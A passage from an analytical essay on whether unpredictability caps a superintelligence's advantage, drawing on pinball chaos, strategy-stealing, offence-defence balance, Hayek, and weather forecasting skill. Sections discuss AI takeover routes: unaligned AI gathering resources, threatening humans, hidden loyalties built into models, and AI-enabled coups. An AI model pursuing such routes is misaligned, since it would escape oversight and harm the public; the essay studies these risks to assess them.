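So each bounce multiplies the error by at least five, and N bounces by at least 5^N. Heninger starts with an error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom. After 12 bounces it has grown to 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk, and the player can no longer predict whether the ball will hit the next disk.

The horizon formula gives the number of bounces before the error reaches 2 cm for different levels of precision.

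| Error in the player's aim | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetre | 3.3 |
| 0.1 micrometre (a thousand times better) | 7.6 |
| 0.1 nanometre, the width of an atom (a million times better) | 11.9 |

Each thousandfold improvement in precision extends the forecast by about four bounces. These figures are upper limits, since the error grows at least fivefold with each bounce, and the last row is close to the physical limit. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, determining the ball's position more precisely would make its velocity less certain, and the forecast would fail after about as many bounces. A full quantum calculation doesn't help either, because it only gives the probability of finding the ball in each place.

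The player already knows all the rules of this game, which are school geometry, so thinking harder would not help. Only better instruments and a better-made board would, and a very intelligent agent might well design them. Heninger allows that a superintelligence might make better predictions than people after eight bounces.

Pinball also illustrates Barak and Edelman's claim about middle horizons. Suppose one forecaster can measure to 0.1 mm and another to 0.1 micrometre. After two bounces, the first is off by 2.5 mm and the second by 2.5 micrometres, but both know which disk the ball will hit. After five bounces, the first is off by 31 cm and the second by a third of a millimetre. After twelve, both forecasts are useless. The better forecaster has a decisive advantage at five bounces but none at two or twelve, so the value of better measurement depends on how far ahead the outcome is decided.

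### Are people already near the ceiling?

AI Impacts uses "headroom" to mean the difference between human intellectual abilities and the best possible ones. Chess has plenty of headroom, and the best computers have been better than the best people since 1997. A superintelligence's advantage is limited when a task is either very easy or close to impossible for everyone. Tic-tac-toe has no headroom because almost everyone learns as a child to force a draw, while predicting a pinball's path over many bounces has very little because the task is so hard.

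Barak and Edelman's argument requires long-term strategy to resemble pinball more than chess. The prevalence of chaotic systems isn't enough to establish this. If it were enough to prevent effective planning, people couldn't have travelled to the Moon or learned to survive in Antarctica. Barak and Edelman can answer that they claim only diminishing gains from intelligence. But then the gains must also run out near the level people have already reached, and their only direct evidence for this is the Swedish table.

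Sotala thinks it would be a strange coincidence if the gains from intelligence ran out at the human level. Human brains are limited by things unrelated to how useful intelligence is, such as the size of the birth canal, the energy neurons use and the speed of their signals. People's mental simulations also seem to hold only about three causal factors and six steps, probably because of limited working memory, and a computer could handle many more.

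He also cites the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed more than 5,000 exceptionally talented Americans for decades. Its results count against the idea that ability stops mattering somewhere below genius. Among people in the top 1% of ability, about 3% of the highest quarter won tenure at one of the top 50 American universities, compared with 0.4% of the lowest quarter. But Barak and Edelman could accept this result and still deny that it applies to statesmen, because they class scientific work as short-term.

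The limits of prediction also change. Weather forecasting relied mostly on guesswork until modern theory made it a field where skill improves forecasts. Sotala expects the behaviour of individuals to become more predictable in a similar way, and notes that programs can already use people's Facebook "likes" to judge their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends do. A simple baseline may look unbeatable only because nobody has yet found the pattern needed to improve on it.

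Sotala accepts that prediction has real limits but still expects AI to improve substantially on human intelligence. He also says that an AI might become a dominant actor within days or weeks, but he means only that he found no lower limit on the time it would take. His evidence makes large gains over humans plausible but gives little indication of how fast they would come.

AI Impacts regards chaos as a real barrier but rejects part of Barak and Edelman's reasoning. Barak and Edelman suggest that beyond the horizon a forecaster needs only modest skill, because a rule of thumb is as good as anything else. AI Impacts replies that finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to use them is itself difficult. The benefit of each extra unit of intelligence falls as a system becomes more chaotic, but it need not fall to zero. AI Impacts therefore thinks the gap between people and a superintelligence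 may be smaller than expected, but it doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete effectively.

### Steering instead of forecasting

Long-term strategy requires long-range prediction only if the strategist has to fix the whole plan in advance. Sotala agrees that no AI could write a master plan covering every contingency, but he points out that experts at most games can't work out a winning strategy from the first move either. They beat novices by responding better to each position as it arises.

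Professional pinball players do much the same. They catch the ball on a flipper, wait, and then aim for a ramp that scores points and sends the ball back to the flipper. Heninger explains that they avoid the parts of the board where the ball's motion is chaotic, because they can't be sure of saving a ball they can't predict.

A player who could touch the ball between bounces would not have to avoid the disks. Suppose she can measure its position to 0.1 mm and nudge it just as precisely. By the next disk, an error of 0.1 mm has grown to roughly half a millimetre, which she measures and corrects. She can keep the ball in play for as long as she likes without predicting more than one bounce ahead. Chaos also helps her, because tiny pushes have large effects a few bounces later. AI Impacts similarly argues that people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds, as long as they adjust what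 they do every day to keep up with the growing uncertainty.

But to steer the ball, the player must keep watching it and have her hands free to push it, and she loses control soon after she leaves the room. She also faces no opponent pushing back, as she would in a war or a market. Heninger guesses that the designers of real pinball machines release extra balls to bring back some of the chaos that expert players avoid. A general who faces a smarter enemy can likewise create confusion on purpose.

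The need for constant correction rules out the most extravagant takeover stories. AI Impacts describes one in which an AI locked in a box makes a remark that slightly changes someone's tone of voice in their next conversation, setting off a chain of events that ends with factories able to kill everyone. No intelligence could foresee such a chain. An AI that relied on correcting its course would have to keep acting in the world for months, and people might notice it and cut off its access.

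Some long-term plans don't need detailed forecasts or much steering. Nobody knows what the world will look like in 2045, but money, computing power and better technology will probably be useful then. An agent can gather them now and decide later how to use them. Unlike a pinball's position, which is confined to the board, these resources can grow with no obvious limit.

Barak answered a version of this objection in a discussion that followed the essay. He divided long-run developments into a predictable part, which a fairly simple rule captures best, and a chaotic part, which is effectively noise. If he is right, a superior mind has little advantage over an ordinary one in forecasting them. But a company can outgrow its rivals without forecasting the economy better than they do. If its engineers are twice as good, it can be far ahead in twenty years.

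### Averages and small edges

Chaos makes the details of a system's behavior unpredictable sooner than the averages. Heninger and Johnson explain that for fairly simple chaotic systems, the statistics of the motion stay predictable even when its exact course is not. Similarly, an insurer cannot predict whose house will burn down next year, but it can estimate how many houses will and price its policies accordingly.

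Statistical predictions can also fail. In some systems the statistics change unpredictably over time. In others they depend on how the system started, so records from one history are a poor guide to another. Heninger and Johnson add that patterns sometimes survive even then, and that a superintelligence might find some that people have missed. It still couldn't recover most of the information that chaos had destroyed.

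This matters for manipulation, which many AI takeover scenarios depend on. Barak and Edelman doubt that a great intelligence could talk people into just anything, and give the example of persuading a dog to give up a bone. Heninger and Johnson argue that if the brain amplifies tiny uncertainties, even a superintelligence can't always predict how a particular person will respond, which makes precise, long-term control of that person harder. But a fraudster who writes to 10,000 people can benefit from a letter that works slightly more often than his last one, even if he can't predict who will reply.

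Small advantages of this kind add up. Suppose an agent makes a series of independent bets at even odds, with equal stakes and a 51% chance of winning each one.

| Number of bets | Chance of ending ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
| 100 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

After 10,000 bets the agent expects 5,100 wins, and luck typically moves the total by about 50 either way. Breaking even would take a run of bad luck twice that size. The expected lead grows in proportion to the number of bets, but the effect of luck grows only with its square root. A smaller edge therefore needs many more bets. With a 50.1% chance of winning each bet, the agent would need about a million bets to have the same 98% chance of being ahead.

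If the agent stakes 2% of its current wealth on each bet, its typical wealth after 10,000 bets is about seven times what it started with, even though the result of any single bet would hardly distinguish it from someone guessing at random.

The result depends on conditions that don't always hold. If all the bets depend on the same event, such as whether a war breaks out, they behave like one bet, and the edge is worth almost nothing. The agent also needs opponents who keep betting. AI Impacts suggests that markets may be best understood as places where patterns disappear because people look for them and respond, so a trader's edge may not last for 10,000 trades.

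Kahneman and Klein count warfare, along with poker, among the fields that are highly uncertain but where the best moves reliably improve the chances of success. Wars and revolutions offer few chances to repeat a bet, and a single loss can be final. But a campaign contains thousands of smaller decisions about supplies, repairs and patrols, and a general who makes each one slightly better may reach the decisive battle with far better odds than 51%.

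### How much of the argument is left

Barak and Edelman's argument correctly rules out one kind of advantage. No agent, however intelligent, can carry out a long plan in which each step depends on the details of a chaotic process. This limits what an AI could do with a head start, regardless of how widely others can access AI.

Unpredictability doesn't imply the broader conclusion that superior intelligence gives little advantage over long periods. An agent can gain an advantage without predicting events ten years ahead. It can revise its plans, work in areas where events are predictable, or win slightly more often than its rivals at something it does every day. How large these advantages can grow depends on the limits to performance in business, politics and war, and nobody can derive those limits from the mathematics of chaos.

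Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at hacking, software engineering and marketing. An actor that was far better than everyone else at these short-term tasks might not need a long-term plan to become very powerful. Their argument is therefore reassuring only if everyone else has comparable short-term tools.

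## The argument from many private agents

An AI system or company trying to outwit everyone else would face opponents who also have AI. Barak and Edelman therefore compare a would-be AI ruler with people who have AI programmers, analysts and security testers working for them, rather than with people as they are now.

### Two firms

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run and staffed entirely by AI. Both have equally good engineers, so the all-AI firm can outcompete the other only through better leadership. Barak and Edelman expect this advantage to be small, because unpredictability limits how much a better mind can improve long-term strategy.

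How much the human executive gives up depends on the kind of advice AI can offer. In Barak and Edelman's "AI Advisor" model, the system might suggest selling a product at a loss and explain that this will raise the firm's market share, which the executive can check. In their "AI CEO" model, the system chooses a strategy that no short explanation can justify and that pays off only if the firm follows it to the end. A chess program's queen sacrifice may be an example, since the only full justification is an enormous tree of moves and replies. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games, and they doubt that a sensible board would follow one blindly.

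They conclude that AIs with long-term goals could not take over unless they were the only powerful AIs in several important fields. Otherwise people could do just as well with AIs that only perform short tasks. Engineers might even extract such tools from a long-term system, as when ideas from AlphaZero helped improve the chess program Stockfish. People can also check many results that they could not have discovered. Quantum mechanics took thousands of years to find, but undergraduates now learn it.

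One reader objected that an AI needs only a single long-range strategy that works, whereas Barak and Edelman have to show that none does. Another pointed out that engineers and scientists plan far ahead too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman made it work. If good engineering needs that kind of planning, a firm whose AI engineers have only short-term goals will have worse engineers than a rival whose AI engineers have long-term goals.

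Chess also provides some evidence against this argument. Barak and Edelman note that in the 1990s and 2000s, a human and a program together consistently beat programs playing alone. No major tournament of this kind seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human would contribute nothing. A human executive might likewise come to contribute nothing, and would also be slow. If she has to understand every decision before approving it, a rival that decides in seconds may change its prices many times before she finishes reading.

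In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) mention a trial in which Anthropic let a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, make every key decision for a small online shop. The model made some absurd choices, and the shop made no profit. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think a future version could do much better. Today's models far surpass Sonnet 3.7, so the result is weak evidence of what an AI chief executive could do now.

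### Knowledge that a centre can't collect

Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) gives a reason to think that many separate decision-makers can outperform one very capable planner. Hayek was answering economists who believed that a planning board with enough information could run an economy. Much useful knowledge, he argued, concerns particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is idle. Such facts are out of date by the time they reach the board, and people can't put some of what they know into words. Hayek therefore wanted the people with the knowledge to make the decisions. Everyone else could learn the little they needed to know from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users worldwide economise without learning why.

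Private agents could make local knowledge more useful. A shopkeeper's agent has information about her stock, her debts and which customers pay late. The leader's model may reason far better than hers, but it doesn't have this information.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens Hayek's case. Cameras, tills and transcripts turn local knowledge into data that a firm can send anywhere, and AI lets headquarters process far more data than any group of managers could. They model a headquarters and local managers, such as those of a café chain, and ask who should own the cafés. If only the manager can hold her local knowledge, she should own her café, because ownership rewards her for learning what the neighbourhood likes. Once AI can transfer what she knows, coordination matters more.

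Let N be the number of cafés and K the number that headquarters can process. Let λ (lambda) be the factor by which central coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and α (alpha) the share of that return, before any coordination gain, that she could get without headquarters. If the managers are alike, central ownership is certain to produce more when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

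Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can process only 20 of them, coordination has to multiply returns about sixfold to guarantee that central ownership is better. If AI lets headquarters process all 100, a gain of just over 20% is enough.

The history of retailing fits this model. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees went from more than half of American retail spending in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that past trends may not predict the effects of much more powerful AI. Small shops may also have lost market share for reasons unrelated to computers, such as big chains' bargaining power with suppliers.

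The economist Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge can also move the other way, from central organizations to individuals. A franchise's headquarters has hard-won skills in marketing and supply, while a manual already covers many of the local decisions. A café owner whose AI has those skills may no longer need the franchise. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it on an innovation task. Sam Altman of OpenAI has predicted billion-dollar companies with one employee. Both sides cite this prediction, because such companies would give one person a great deal of power but many more people might be able to try to build one.

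Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model fits partners better than rivals. Its headquarters and managers bargain over how to share what they produce together, and they jointly choose the ownership arrangement. A competitor or a hostile state has strong reason to keep its knowledge to itself, even if that knowledge can be recorded. Hayek's argument is therefore stronger between rivals than within a firm.

The exception is an AI supplier that serves all the rivals, because their agents' requests pass through its machines. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) takes Hayek to imply that even an all-powerful language model couldn't handle truly dispersed knowledge. But he fears that a few companies will centralise information anyway, because so many people will get it from their systems.

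### Copying the winner's strategy

Local knowledge might let many agents do some things better than the leader, but Paul Christiano's argument requires only that they do equally well. Suppose an AI with harmful aims controls 1% of the world's resources, and humans control the other 99%, split among 99 groups that each have as much as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI, each should expect to end up with as much as the AI, leaving humans with 99% of the total. Christiano credits this argument to another AI researcher, Jessica Taylor.

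*The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019) states the assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one whose aims conflict with ours) could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to do with it. For example, if the AI gets rich by trading shares and building data centres, a group's own AI can do the same and put the money in the group's account.

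The name comes from game theory. In some board games an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy in such a game, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy herself. Both players could then guarantee a win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have a winning strategy.

Christiano's version isn't a proof. Each group needs AI about as good as its opponent's, and that AI has to work for the group. Resources also have to bring influence in proportion, with no bonus for size. He offers the assumption as a plausible starting point and describes many ways it could fail, including these:

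- Aligning AI may be too hard. If every sufficiently capable AI ends up with aims of its own, then building one serves those aims and nobody else's. Christiano thinks this is the most important failure.

- Humans are fragile. An AI that doesn't need clean air or food can threaten to release a plague, and humans can't threaten it in the same way. The weakness may also run in the other direction, because machines depend on power stations and chip factories.

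- People can be talked out of their values. A group that protects itself by refusing to listen to outsiders also gives up much of what it could learn from them.

- A small party can make threats that a large one can't. The holders of 1% might threaten to destroy everything unless they get half. The holders of 99% have too much to lose to copy them.

- An actor that doesn't much care whether the world survives can use dangerous but productive methods that others have to avoid.

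- Many people care more about the present than the distant future, so they will spend resources that an AI would invest. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage for the AI that doesn't compound. The researcher Wei Dai replied that even a one-time loss could cost humanity much of what the future might be worth.

In the discussion below the post, Christiano added that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Dai also argued that people can't copy a strategy that is too subtle for them to understand, and that an AI that goes along with its user's mistakes will do worse than one that simply pursues its goal. Christiano answered that users can ask their AI to make money and ensure that they stay in control of it, and let the AI choose the strategy. But that makes the AI a chief executive, which Barak and Edelman think a board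 would refuse to trust. If Dai is right, the human-led firm can keep up only by following advice that it can't check.

Even if the assumption holds, it only preserves the shares that people start with. It protects a well-equipped majority against a clever minority, but an actor that starts with 60% of the relevant resources will keep that share. And a group whose best model is three months old may have to wait three months before it can copy the leader's strategy, and the leader may have moved on by then.

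### When attack is cheaper than defence

The offence-defence balance describes whether attacking or defending takes fewer resources when both sides have the same technology. A society with millions of capable agents can still lose to one attacker if attacking takes few enough resources.

Biological weapons probably favour attack, because someone who releases an engineered virus has to succeed only once, in one place, while defenders have to notice it, develop a vaccine and get it to billions of people. Encryption favours defence, because each extra bit in a secret key doubles the work of an attacker who tries every possible key. Going from 128 bits to 256 slows the user's computer slightly and multiplies that work by about 3 × 10³⁸.

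Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that the balance can also change as both sides invest more, favouring the attacker at first and the defender later. An invader can mass its troops on one stretch of a border, so doubling both armies helps the invader while the defender has too few soldiers to cover the whole length. Once the border is fully manned, further doubling helps the defender. If AI agents work the same way, giving everyone more of them could make people less safe before it makes them safer.

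Barak and Edelman hope that software will favour defenders over attackers. Programmers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, which is called formal verification. This is laborious, but AI assistants could help people verify far more of the important systems. Verification would also protect against human criminals, so it is worth doing even if no AI ever tries to take over.

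In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Eric Drexler also expects provably secure software to come early, because AI is improving fast at writing code and proving theorems. He expects the mass deployment of defensive weapons to come last, since it needs factories as well as designs. If he has the order right, AI could secure a country's computers years before it could protect the country's cities from missiles. Drexler thinks states may compete over offensive weapons in those years and turn to defensive ones afterwards.

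#### The danger of wide access

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nearly all the balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people worldwide. Other people's capable AI agents might catch many of them, but a few dozen successes would be a catastrophe.

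The danger Bostrom describes arises because states have limited means of preventing crimes before they happen, there is little effective global government, and almost any outcome will have some people who want it. His proposed remedies are far stronger policing and global governance, possibly with constant surveillance of everyone. He recognises that these would bring serious risks. They would also concentrate power in the way that private agents are supposed to prevent. Goldfarb, who thinks AI is likely to spread widely, also warns that it could lower the barriers to cyberattacks, misinformation campaigns and advanced weapons.

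In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, suggests avoiding these dangers by speeding up technologies that make defence easier, such as air filtration, early detection of new viruses, secure software and tools that help readers spot false claims. Mountains helped Switzerland stay independent without making it a threat to its neighbours, and he hopes these technologies can do the same for places without mountains.

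Buterin's approach works best for tools that do only one job, such as air filters, which cannot be used in an attack. A model that finds software flaws or understands how viruses spread can help both defenders and attackers. The approach therefore gives clear guidance on filters and encryption but much less on whether to release a general-purpose model. Buterin is also wary of relying on a balance between many AIs. He thinks such a balance is inherently unstable, based on his experience with Ethereum, whose developers have worked hard to stop any one program or group from dominating the network.

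### Agents that only look separate

A million people who each have their own agent may still all depend on one company. Suppose 100 agents each have a 5% chance of failing on a given day. If their failures are independent, about five will fail, and the chance of more than half failing is practically zero. If they all run on the same model and share a flaw, there is a 5% chance that all 100 will fail together. The average number of failures is the same, but only the shared flaw creates a realistic chance of leaving a society with no working agents.

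Ordinary software has already failed in this way. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate. Unrelated hospitals and airlines lost their systems on the same morning. CrowdStrike caused the failure by accident and tried to fix it, but an AI supplier that wanted to win a conflict could switch off its rivals' agents, or train them in advance to give slightly worse advice on the subjects that mattered. Using several suppliers reduces this risk, and Goldfarb expects competition between models to limit how much power any developer can gain. Using several suppliers helps less if they trained their models on one another's answers, because the models may then share the same flaws.

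Actors with equal models can also have very unequal amounts of computing power. Suppose a leader runs 5 million copies of a model and a million smaller actors each run 10 copies of the same one. The smaller actors run 10 million copies in total, twice as many as the leader. But in a lawsuit or a bidding war, each of them faces an opponent with up to half a million times its resources. Their greater numbers help them only if they act together.

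It is hard for many parties to act together. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that n parties dealing directly with one another need n(n − 1) links, counting each direction separately, while a central hub needs only n. For 1,000 parties, that is 999,000 links against 1,000. In trade, the prices Hayek described remove much of this need for communication, because the buyers of tin don't have to talk to each other. Prices don't help as much with common defence, where everyone gains from stopping an aggressor but each would prefer to leave the effort to others.

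AI agents might make bargaining easy enough to change this, and experiments with negotiating agents can partly test whether they do. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite 2025 studies in which teams of language-model agents often did no better than one strong agent. Private actors could instead coordinate through a shared platform. Goldfarb notes that online marketplaces already coordinate millions of small sellers who make their own business decisions. But a platform's owner can cut any seller off from the whole network, so coordinating this way would make the owner a new leader.

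### Taking power without anyone's cooperation

Leaders are also limited by their need for many people's cooperation. Someone who wants to seize a country needs soldiers who will follow orders and officials who will keep government offices running, and coups have failed because such people refused. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check by doing the work of soldiers and officials, so that a small group would no longer need their cooperation.

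Exclusive access to the best AI is one of the main routes they describe. A few people at the head of an AI project, or the politicians who control it, could set huge numbers of copies of it to work on weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking before anyone outside had an equal system. This danger would be greatest if AI had begun to automate AI research, since the internal model's lead could then grow quickly. The group could hack or command the automated forces the state already relied on, so it might not need to defeat a whole society in open conflict.

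The other routes work even if AI is widely available. A head of state could replace civil servants and troops with AI systems that obey only him. Developers could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that is hard for anyone else to detect. Two ministries might then believe their AI advisers were independent when both served the same person.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and outsiders to audit the systems for hidden loyalties. They also recommend sharing the most powerful capabilities among several independent groups and buying military AI from more than one developer. These measures are much narrower than giving everyone an agent. If a court, a parliamentary committee and a rival company had access to the strongest model on the day it started working, they could do more to stop a coup than 100 million subscribers to a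 weaker version released months later.

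## Forecasting weather, economies and life outcomes

Barak and Edelman's argument depends on how soon forecasts stop beating a simple baseline. Meteorologists, economists and sociologists have tested complex models against simple ones for decades, so their records show how far into the future the complex models remain more accurate.

### Measuring skill

A skill score compares a model's error E_m with a baseline's error E_b on the same events:

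S = 1 − E_m / E_b.

A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast that matches the baseline scores 0, and a worse one gets a negative score. If error is measured as mean squared error and the baseline is the long-run average, the score is the share of the variance that the forecast explains.

Suppose a shop's weekly sales vary around a steady average. Each week's distance from that average is 0.8 times the previous week's, plus random noise. A forecaster who knows this rule predicts that the distance h weeks from now will be 0.8^h times today's. The correlation between the two distances is also 0.8^h, so the forecast explains 0.64^h of the variance (the square of the correlation). This is 64% at one week, about 11% at five weeks and about 1% at ten. Nobody who sees only past sales can do better, because the rest of the variance comes from noise that hasn't happened yet.

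At short range, forecasting no change is a better baseline than forecasting the average. Its squared error is 2(1 − 0.8^h) times the variance, and the perfect model's is 1 − 0.64^h times the variance, so the perfect model scores (1 − 0.8^h)/2 against it.

| Weeks ahead | Skill against the average | Skill against "no change" | Skill against the better baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 10% | 10% |
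| 2 | 41% | 18% | 18% |
| 3 | 26% | 24% | 24% |
| 4 | 17% | 30% | 17% |
| 5 | 11% | 34% | 11% |
| 10 | 1% | 45% | 1% |

Against the better baseline, skill peaks at three weeks, which fits Barak and Edelman's expectation of a peak at middle horizons. The table also shows how easily a forecaster can make a model look good by choosing a weaker baseline. At ten weeks, this model shows a 45% improvement over "no change" but explains only 1% of the variance.

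Slightly imperfect models do worse at long range. If the forecaster believes that 0.9 of each distance from the average remains after a week, when the true figure is 0.8, the score against the average falls to about 4% at five weeks and to −5% at ten, which is worse than predicting the average. AI Impacts notes that, far enough ahead, a detailed model of the atmosphere likewise predicts the weather worse than historical statistics do.

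### Weather

Since 1981 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has tracked how many days ahead its forecasts meet a fixed standard. It compares forecast and actual departures from normal conditions about 5.5 km up, where the large-scale flow steers the weather, and a forecast meets the standard while the correlation between the two is at least 80%. At 80%, a properly scaled forecast explains 64% of the variance, as the sales forecaster does one week ahead. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) puts the gain in range at about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005.

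Weather forecasts are still improving. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, report that the error of six-day forecasts reached its lowest level yet in both hemispheres. Easier weather doesn't explain the gain in the north, because forecasts that simply assume no change got worse there. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls the year's improvement the largest in over a decade and credits upgrades from late 2024. Those upgrades helped much more at short range. According to Haiden and colleagues, they cut the error of temperature forecasts in the northern winter by 11% one day ahead and by 2% ten days ahead.

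Machine-learned models have brought a larger improvement. They learn from about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. Haiden (2026) finds that ECMWF's learned system is 10 to 15% more skilful than its physics-based one at forecasting temperature near the ground. The physics-based forecast had improved by about 1% a year, so the gain equals a decade or more of ordinary progress.

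AI weather forecasting also spreads easily. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather*, note that learned models, once trained, run up to 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based ones. A small country's weather service can therefore run a good one without a supercomputer.

#### Where the two-week limit comes from

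Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the usual estimate of how far ahead weather can be forecast to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a deeper reason for the limit. Better measurement always extends the forecast in an ordinary chaotic system, but Lorenz argued that the atmosphere is harder to predict because errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones.

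An invented example shows why this creates a hard limit. Suppose errors in features half the size of the largest weather patterns take 5 days to spread to those patterns, and each further halving of feature size adds a step that takes 0.63 times as long as the one before, as a standard theory of turbulence predicts. The steps take 5 days, 3.2 days, 2 days and so on, and even infinitely many of them add up to only 13.5 days. A forecaster who shrinks the initial error from the size of a storm to the size of a raindrop gains a few days, and one who shrinks it further gains almost nothing.

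Selz and Craig's *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* describes how tiny errors spread through the atmosphere. They grow very quickly where moist air rises and can scramble the pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours. Gravity waves then carry the errors outward, and after about two weeks they affect even patterns the size of the planet. Today's forecasts fail earlier because their starting errors are already large enough to disturb whole weather systems. The paper cites an estimate that the growth of tiny errors, known as the "butterfly effect", would become the main limit on forecasts only once starting errors fell to about 10% of their present size.

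Weather forecasts therefore still have some room to improve. Vonich and Hakim cite a study in which a tenfold cut in starting errors would extend skilful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days, and simulations that put the limit at 17 days there and beyond 20 in the tropics. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) find that a leading learned model, Pangu-Weather, stays skilful for 9.3 days by a looser standard, a correlation of 0.6. Near-perfect measurement of starting conditions might extend skilful forecasts by about a week.

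#### A forecast that lasted 27 days

Vonich and Hakim challenged the limit with GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind. They ran a forecast from each of 732 starting times in 2020 and compared it with what happened. They then worked backwards through the network to find which changes to the starting conditions would have reduced the error, made those changes and repeated the process over longer and longer windows. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times they extended the search to 32 days, and the forecasts had useful skill for 27.5 days.

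They argue that their search should have failed if no starting point could lead to a skilful forecast beyond two weeks. They suggest that small errors may affect the large-scale weather only weakly. But nobody can use the method to forecast, because it requires knowing the weather of the following weeks.

The adjusted starting points may also have corrected GraphCast's own faults instead of errors in the observations. Vonich and Hakim checked this by running Pangu-Weather from the same starting points. The adjustments cut GraphCast's error four days ahead by 62%, but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%.

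Their follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), makes the first result harder to interpret. They left the starting conditions alone and instead adjusted GraphCast itself, applying a correction of about 90,000 numbers to a model with 36.7 million. This improved the ten-day forecast about as much as adjusting the starting conditions had. They then adjusted both together, but accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. With that check, the changes to the starting conditions alone cut GraphCast's error by 31% instead of 79%, and Pangu-Weather's improvement rose from 14% to 21%.

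Vonich and Hakim now say they are uncertain whether the 30-day result shows that the atmosphere is predictable for longer. The search may have partly overfitted, finding settings that reproduce one particular month without capturing why the weather unfolded as it did. But the 32-day search had to match about 60 times as many numbers as it could adjust, so pure coincidence is unlikely.

#### Models without butterflies

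GraphCast also seems to lack the mechanism that produces Lorenz's limit. Selz and Craig started six learned models from conditions that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. None reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed no rapid early growth of errors. In others, the growth came from numerical noise and sometimes depended on the type of processor. Chen and colleagues tested four models that generate many possible forecasts at once. Errors spread to larger scales, but small errors still did not grow quickly at first. Both studies used a single starting date, 26 June 2021, chosen for its storms over North America.

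Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which leave out small, fast motions. A model trained on them learns the average effect of a thunderstorm on the large-scale flow without tracking the storm, so errors in tracking it never enter the forecast. In a toy system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, models trained on every detail were about seven times worse at forecasting the slow variables than models trained only on the slow variables at coarse time steps. Pangu-Weather shows the same trade-off, with the version that advances 24 hours at a time staying skilful for 9.3 days, while the hourly version has more realistic error growth but is skilful for only 2.0 days. The toy system is cleaner evidence, because the hourly version also takes 24 times as many steps a day, each of which can add error.

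These findings weaken Vonich and Hakim's case but don't refute it. A model that doesn't reproduce the butterfly effect can't show that the effect is harmless to real forecasts. But Vonich and Hakim matched GraphCast to a record of the real atmosphere, where the effect presumably did operate. The disagreement therefore depends on how much of the match is overfitting, which would take independent observations and more models to settle.

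Learned models can also become less accurate than an almanac when run far enough ahead. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine of them for a simulated year. Some became unstable, some drifted and some failed to reproduce the seasons. Forecasts of averages remain useful further ahead. ECMWF issues outlooks for up to 46 days ahead, and Haiden and colleagues report that the outlooks' advantage over a forecast of "no change" is growing.

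### Sales, prices and exchange rates

Business forecasters have no equations of motion, so they compare methods in open competitions. The best known are the M competitions, named after the statistician Spyros Makridakis. Organisers publish thousands of data series, hold back the most recent values and score entrants' forecasts of those values.

| | M4 (2018) | M5 (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Series | 100,000, mostly business and economic | 42,840, unit sales at Walmart |
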